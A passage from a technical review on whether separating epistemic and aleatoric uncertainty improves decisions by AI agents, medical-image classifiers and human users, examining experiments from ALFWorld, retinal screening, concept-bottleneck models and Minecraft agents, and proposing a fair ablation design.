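The score also failed to flag the first mistake. In ALFWorld runs with a mistake, the first came about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth for Llama, and both models stated a confidence of about 0.85 in that action. The agent later undid the damage in about 60% of these runs, but no more than 10% of them succeeded, largely because the repair had used up too many steps.

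Multiplying the step confidences assumes that the steps fail independently. But if the only risk is that the agent has misunderstood the goal, the steps fail together. For ten steps that are each 90% likely to be right, the chance that all are right is 35% if they are independent and 90% if they fail together. One confidence score per step can't distinguish these cases, but an estimate of the uncertainty that all steps share could. For Qwen on ALFWorld, multiplying the actual success rates of the first 20 steps gives a 49% chance of no mistakes, while the true figure was 62%.

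None of these experiments tested separate epistemic and aleatoric estimates. They show that a single self-reported confidence score is often a poor guide, but two self-reported scores could have the same faults.

### Whether two numbers are enough

Lin and colleagues divide an agent's uncertainty into five sources, each with its own remedies. The first two are the classical pair.

| Source | Example | Possible response |
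|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | A request has several valid readings | Ask the user |
| Missing knowledge | The model's information is out of date | Look it up or hand the case over |
| Tools and surroundings | Two searches contradict each other | Repeat the search or use another source |
| Earlier steps | A misread file affects all later work | Go back or make a new plan |
| Other agents | Several agents repeat the same mistake | Seek independent evidence |

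PROUR's "check" covers most of the second and third rows and part of the fourth. One number for all these problems is enough if the same verifier can handle them all, but not if the agent has to choose between repeating a search and undoing an hour of work.

Even an exact estimate for every source would leave out what a particular question can achieve. Lin and colleagues describe a method by Deng and colleagues that scores each possible question $q$ by the information its answer $A_q$ is expected to give about the user's intention $\theta$:

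$$q^* = \arg\max_q\; I(\theta; A_q \mid h_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the history so far. The agent asks only if the expected gain exceeds the penalty for bothering the user. A question that the user can't answer scores zero, however uncertain the agent is about the subject.

Information about the user's intention can still come too late. Suppose an agent judges a customer equally likely to want to fly on Monday or Tuesday. Its confidence and both uncertainty estimates can be the same before and after it books a non-refundable ticket for one of those days. Asking before it books raises the chance of the right ticket from 50% to 100%, but asking afterwards can only reveal whether it chose the wrong day.

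Lin and colleagues therefore favour estimating the benefit of each intervention, which is the expected result of intervening now minus the expected result of carrying on. A threshold on the risk of failure is the best policy only if this benefit always rises with the risk, as it does when the only alternative is to abstain for a fixed penalty. An agent with a benefit estimate for each action wouldn't need to label its uncertainty as epistemic or aleatoric. But these estimates are hard to get, because a record of a finished run doesn't show what would have happened if the agent had asked.

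## Uncertainty scores as inputs to learned policies and human decisions

When a designer can't work out in advance what each action would achieve, a policy can learn it from past cases. The policy takes the uncertainty scores as inputs, along with any other available information, and learns how much weight to give them. A person who sees the scores next to a prediction can also decide how much weight to give them.

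### Why more inputs should help

*CRC-Router* (2026) proposes a system for routing medical cases. It argues against relying on confidence alone and recommends combining entropy, epistemic and aleatoric estimates, and a measure of how unusual the input is.

In principle, a policy that learns from unlimited data can do no worse with separate aleatoric and epistemic estimates than with only their total. It can add the two up, so it can copy any policy that uses only the total.

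This argument applies to total uncertainty but not always to the confidence score. With three classes, the predictions (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.77, 0.115, 0.115) both have an entropy of about 1 bit, but their confidences are 0.50 and 0.77. A policy that receives only the two entropy estimates can't distinguish these cases, although a calibrated model would be wrong in 50% of the first kind and 23% of the second. The policy should therefore receive the confidence score as well as the two estimates. This problem doesn't arise with two classes, because the total then determines the confidence.

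### Limits of the argument

Real policies learn from limited data, so adding a second score can make them worse. Suppose a policy has 1,000 labelled cases and should abstain wherever the error rate is above 30%. If it sorts the cases into ten levels of confidence, each level has about 100 cases. If it also sorts them into ten levels of a second score, each combination has only about ten. The policy should not abstain where the true error rate is 20%, but the observed rate exceeds 30% by chance in 12% of groups of ten, compared with less than 1% of groups of 100. Smoother policies need less data but can have the same problem. For example, Gogulapati's logistic regression ranked errors worse with a feature distance than without it.

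A policy that already sees the raw input may gain nothing from the scores, even with unlimited data. If a fixed model computes the scores $z$ from the input $x$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[u(a) \mid x, z] = \mathbb{E}[u(a) \mid x]$$

for every action $a$, so the scores can't change which action is best. They can still be a useful shortcut. An epistemic estimate might show that the model's training set had few images of a certain kind, which the policy would otherwise have to learn from its own mistakes.

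The meaning of a score can also change after a policy has learned to use it. *Model-Agnostic Dynamic Feature Selection with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) added increasing noise to half the features in its test data. The epistemic estimate rose, as it should, but so did the calibration error. A policy that had learned how often predictions with 0.8 confidence are correct would then be relying on an outdated rate.

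*Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of facial expression recognition, found that both the aleatoric and epistemic estimates rose when images were corrupted. The aleatoric estimate still tracked annotator disagreement more closely, and the epistemic estimate tracked the corruption more closely. But a router that learned to treat every high aleatoric estimate as an ambiguous expression could misroute blurred photos.

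### What ablations have found

The most direct experiment would train the same policy with confidence alone, with both epistemic and aleatoric estimates, and with all available inputs, then compare the results on shifted data. The closest evidence comes from ablations of other inputs. *Test-Time Confidence Adaptation under RL-Induced Trajectory Shift* (2026) trains a scorer to estimate whether a language model's answer is right, then adapts it to a model whose behaviour reinforcement learning has changed. Removing the features that measure how stable the model's behaviour is worsened all four performance measures on every dataset.

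Removing another group of 24 features made the scorer worse at separating right answers from wrong ones on all four datasets, but improved its calibration on three. The features could therefore help a policy for a reviewer who can check 100 answers a day, which mainly requires a good ranking. They could harm a policy where each check has a fixed price, because it also requires accurate probabilities.

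The facial-expression paper attributes its learned router's success to the different information in the two estimates. But for abstention alone, the ordinary confidence score did better than the epistemic one, with an area under the risk-coverage curve of 0.073 compared with 0.086 (lower is better). Under the heaviest corruption, a single network with calibrated confidence also had a lower calibration error than the ensemble (0.151 compared with 0.170). The paper recommends calibrated confidence to anyone who only wants to avoid wrong predictions, partly because it takes less computation.

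### Combining scores in medical images

Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, combines two scores with a fixed formula. The model marks blood vessels in photographs of the retina by giving each pixel a probability $p$ of belonging to a vessel. The policy sends the pixels with the highest score

$$s = u\,(1-c), \qquad c = 2\,|p - 0.5|$$

to a human reviewer, where $u$ measures disagreement between several predictions and $c$ is the confidence. Two pixels might both have a disagreement of 0.05 but vessel probabilities of 0.52 and 0.92. Their scores are 0.048 and 0.008, so the first has priority.

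Maganti measured disagreement in two ways, with 30 dropout passes and with six flipped or rotated copies of the image. The table shows how much each rule reduced the error rate on the pixels it didn't send to a reviewer.

| Source of disagreement | Score | Pixels sent to reviewer | Reduction in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Disagreement | 33.4% | 26.5% |
| Dropout | Disagreement × lack of confidence | 10.9% | 48.8% |
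| Flips and rotations | Disagreement | 13.2% | 55.1% |
| Flips and rotations | Disagreement × lack of confidence | 12.1% | 55.1% |

Multiplying by the lack of confidence helped a lot with dropout and hardly at all with flips and rotations. Confidence may account for most of the gain with dropout, but Maganti didn't compare these rules with one that uses confidence alone. The results list an AUROC of 0.5, the value for guessing, for the ordinary network at detecting its own errors, as if its probabilities contained no information about uncertainty. The quality of the dropout scores is also unclear, because their AUROC with 30 passes was 0.722 in the main experiment and 0.838 in another.

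The formula gives a pixel a score of zero if every pass assigns it a probability of exactly 0.5, because the passes don't disagree. This pixel would be among the last to reach the reviewer, even though the predictions favor neither class. A learned policy could avoid this by giving weight to low confidence even when the predictions agree.

Slight noise and blur made the scores much less useful than switching to photographs from two other collections did. On those collections, the AUROC for detecting errors fell only from 0.850 to 0.846 and 0.835. A rule that sent the most uncertain pixels of each image to the reviewer reduced the error rate by 45.6% on clean images, but by only 7.9% on images with slight noise and blur. Under much stronger noise and blur, the reduction was 25.0%.

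In screening for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, some mistakes are much worse than others. *Not Just How Much, But Where* therefore splits the epistemic estimate by class. If the model's passes give class $k$ an average probability $\mu_k$ with variance $\sigma_k^2$, the contribution of that class is

$$C_k = \frac{\sigma_k^2}{2\mu_k}$$

and the contributions add up to roughly the mutual information. A variance of 0.01 contributes 0.01 nats for a class with an average probability of 0.5 and 0.1 nats for a class with 0.05. Disagreement about a rare disease therefore counts for more.

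The experiment pooled about 40,000 eye photographs and divided them into four grades of severity, two of which need treatment. The table shows the share of serious cases that the model classified as safe, counting only those left after it referred 20% of all images to a doctor.

| Score used to choose images for the doctor | Serious cases called safe |
|---|---|
| Lack of confidence | 43.9% |
| Entropy | 40.1% |
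| Mutual information | 33.9% |
| Largest $C_k$ of the two serious grades | 30.2% |

Mutual information did clearly better than confidence, and neither score depends on which grades are serious. This is one of the better results for a separate epistemic estimate. The further gain from the class-specific score is harder to attribute. Suppose two images each have a 0.6 probability of being healthy, with the remaining 0.4 on a mild grade for one and on a severe grade for the other. Only the second is dangerous, and the averaged prediction already shows this without any epistemic estimate. The experiment didn't include a score based only on the total probability of the serious grades, so it can't show how much of the gain came from knowing the class and how much from measuring disagreement about it.

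The ranking of the scores also depended on how the researchers sampled the model's predictions. With the original Bayesian network, the rate of missed serious cases, averaged over all levels of coverage, was 0.285 for the class-specific score and 0.436 for mutual information. With dropout, the two were almost equal, at 0.419 and 0.425. A third score, which counts only uncertainty that shifts probability between safe and serious grades, had the lowest average rate with dropout (0.197) and with an ensemble (0.223). A hospital that replaced its uncertainty method would therefore have to choose its score again.

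### Models built for separation

Low correlation between two estimates is useful only if it leads to better actions. Mukherjee and colleagues reported only the accuracy within each of their four groups of questions, but these figures are enough to compare their separated model with semantic entropy under a simple rule of abstaining on every question with a high epistemic estimate. About half the questions remain with either method. Accuracy rises from 71% to 80% for the separated model and from 67% to 78% for semantic entropy. The separated model was more accurate to begin with, but abstaining improved it slightly less, so the separation brought no clear advantage in avoiding wrong answers.

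An overlapping team, Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026), tested a more specific use in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*. Their model, CREDENCE, also predicts concepts before its final answer. It takes its epistemic estimate from disagreement between five predictors and its aleatoric estimate from an output trained on annotator disagreement. They replaced the five most uncertain concepts with their true values and measured the change in accuracy on the final label.

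Using epistemic uncertainty to choose which concepts to correct improved accuracy by 2.1 points on SST-2's film reviews and 6.4 points on CEBaB's restaurant reviews. Using aleatoric uncertainty improved it by 19.1 and 18.7 points. A correction can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, which is often called irreducible, because it supplies information from outside the text, much as a user does by saying which country's release date they want. The researchers suggest that people disagree most about the concepts that have the most influence on the final label.

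The size of these gains is doubtful. Every version of CREDENCE had an accuracy of at least 88.6% on SST-2, so a gain of 19.1 points would put accuracy above 100%. The test must have started from a weaker model or a harder set of reviews. CEBaB has only four concepts, so correcting the top five should correct all of them, whichever estimate is used to rank them.

The comparison also needs a baseline that uses confidence. The final classifier in CREDENCE is linear, so correcting concept $k$ from its predicted probability $p_k$ to 0 or 1 changes a label's score by the concept's weight $w_k$ times the size of the correction. If the probabilities are calibrated, the expected square of this change is

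$$w_k^2\,p_k(1-p_k)$$

A policy could correct the concepts with the highest values first, without separating the two kinds of uncertainty. If people do disagree most about the influential concepts, this policy might correct many of the same ones.

When Mukherjee and colleagues used CREDENCE to sort whole reviews into four groups, the pattern resembled that of the other separated model. Accuracy was 85.7% in the group proposed for human review, higher than the 78.8% in the group proposed for automatic acceptance. Human review might still be worthwhile if the aim is to record that readers disagree.

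### Confidence in perception and in reasoning

The scores can also be divided by the stage at which a mistake might happen. In *Uncertainty in Action*, Yu, Shah and colleagues (2025) asked agents in the video game Minecraft how confident they were in what they saw and in what they planned to do. The agents had 30 tasks, from finding a pig to obtaining a diamond.

| Confidence score | AUROC | Calibration error |
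|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.79 | 0.22 |
| Reasoning | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| Both, averaged over the steps | 0.76 | 0.18 |

The combined score was the best calibrated, while perception confidence best separated successes from failures, with an AUROC of 0.79. But the perception and reasoning scores may have been predicting different things, because Yu and colleagues checked perception against the true state of the game and reasoning against success in the task. An agent can see a pig correctly and still fail to reach it, so perception confidence isn't necessarily the best warning of a failed task.

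The study didn't train a policy on the two scores. Training one could be useful, because an agent could look again when it has low confidence in what it sees and replan when it has low confidence in its plan. Changing the prompt had a larger effect than splitting the score. When GPT-4V reasoned step by step before stating its confidence, its AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.83.

### What people do with the two kinds

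A person who sees an uncertainty estimate may ignore it, misunderstand it or overreact to it. Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Unknown*, a study led from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, tested this in two experiments with 80 participants each. The participants estimated house prices, saw a price range from a simulated AI adviser and could then revise their estimates. The researchers measured reliance as

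$$\frac{\text{revised estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

using the middle of the range as the advice. Someone who goes from $300,000 to $380,000 after advice of $400,000 has a reliance of 0.8.

In the first experiment, half the participants learned that the adviser's uncertainty came from variation in the data (aleatoric), and the other half that it came from the adviser's limited knowledge (epistemic). After passing a required comprehension test, each participant priced 12 houses, with the adviser's stated uncertainty ranging from 3% to 90%. Reliance on the adviser fell as the uncertainty rose, and it fell about 50% faster with the epistemic label, but this difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.08).

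In the second experiment, all participants saw a price range for each of 16 homes. Half also saw separate ratings of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, from "very low" to "very high". Average reliance was 0.45 with these ratings and 0.48 without them, and the difference was again not significant. Participants who saw the ratings relied less on the advice when either kind of uncertainty was high, and they responded to the two kinds in much the same way. Their average reliance was 0.88 when both ratings were very low and 0.18 when both were very high.

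Holstein and colleagues conclude that people respond more strongly to epistemic than to aleatoric uncertainty when they see only one kind, but not when they see both. The evidence for this change in strategy is weak. The evidence for the stronger response to epistemic uncertainty is a result with p = 0.08, and in the second experiment reliance fell slightly faster with aleatoric uncertainty than with epistemic.

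The separate ratings seemed to make people reject advice more often when uncertainty was high. In an exploratory analysis, this effect was significant for high aleatoric uncertainty (p = 0.026) and just missed significance for high epistemic uncertainty (p = 0.053). It isn't clear that the extra rejections were good decisions. Ignoring the adviser makes more sense when it lacks knowledge that the buyer has than when prices vary a lot, because the buyer faces the same variation either way.

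The study didn't examine whether the participants' estimates became more accurate. Earlier research on showing people a single uncertainty score had mixed results. Holstein and colleagues cite a set of three experiments in which seeing the score improved people's performance, and another study in which it improved their trust in the system but not their performance.

The first experiment also gave participants little reason to use the labels. Whichever label they saw, the middle of the price range was off from the true price by three quarters of the stated uncertainty. Participants could only decide how far to follow the advice, so a perfect decision-maker would have ignored the label. The lack of a clear difference is therefore not evidence that people can't use the distinction. If participants could have paid for a local agent's opinion, the epistemic label might have helped them decide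 when to buy it.

### A fair test

To test whether a second uncertainty score improves decisions, researchers could train the same kind of policy several times on the same cases, changing only which scores it receives as inputs. All the scores should come from the same ensemble, so that gains from better predictions aren't mistaken for gains from better uncertainty estimates.

| Inputs to the policy | Purpose |
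|---|---|
| Calibrated confidence | Gives the baseline |
| Confidence and the full averaged prediction | Restores what a single confidence score leaves out |
| The same, plus shuffled epistemic and aleatoric estimates | Shows the effect of adding uninformative inputs |
| The same, plus the real estimates | Shows the value of the split |

For the shuffled version, the researchers would swap the pairs of estimates between cases with nearly the same averaged prediction, so the shuffled numbers would look realistic but add no information about the individual case. If the policy did equally well with the real and the shuffled estimates, any improvement over the baseline would have another cause. Repeating the test with different amounts of training data would show how many labelled cases a policy needs before the real estimates help.

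Every version of the policy needs the same actions and the freedom to take each one separately, which the baseline in the robot-arm experiment lacked. The measure of success should be the average payoff after all fees and penalties, because AUROC and the balance between groups of cases don't show whether decisions improved.

The result can also depend on how much computation each method uses. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) compares uncertainty scores for robots by their rank correlation with failure across tasks. Epistemic scores based on disagreement between two trained policies had correlations of 0.37 to 0.75, while entropy-based scores from one policy had correlations of −0.14 to 0.43. A different score that needed only one policy reached 0.77, which weakens the case for a clear advantage of the epistemic scores. A fair comparison would therefore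 let the baseline use as much computation as an ensemble, for example on a larger network or more training.

Researchers should finalize the calibration, thresholds and policy before they look at any shifted data, then test several kinds and strengths of shift separately. Maganti's rule kept most of its value on new collections of photographs but lost most of it under slight blur. At least one kind of shift should be absent from all the training and tuning data. Otherwise the policy can learn in advance what the scores mean under every shift it is tested on, which isn't possible for a hospital with a new scanner.
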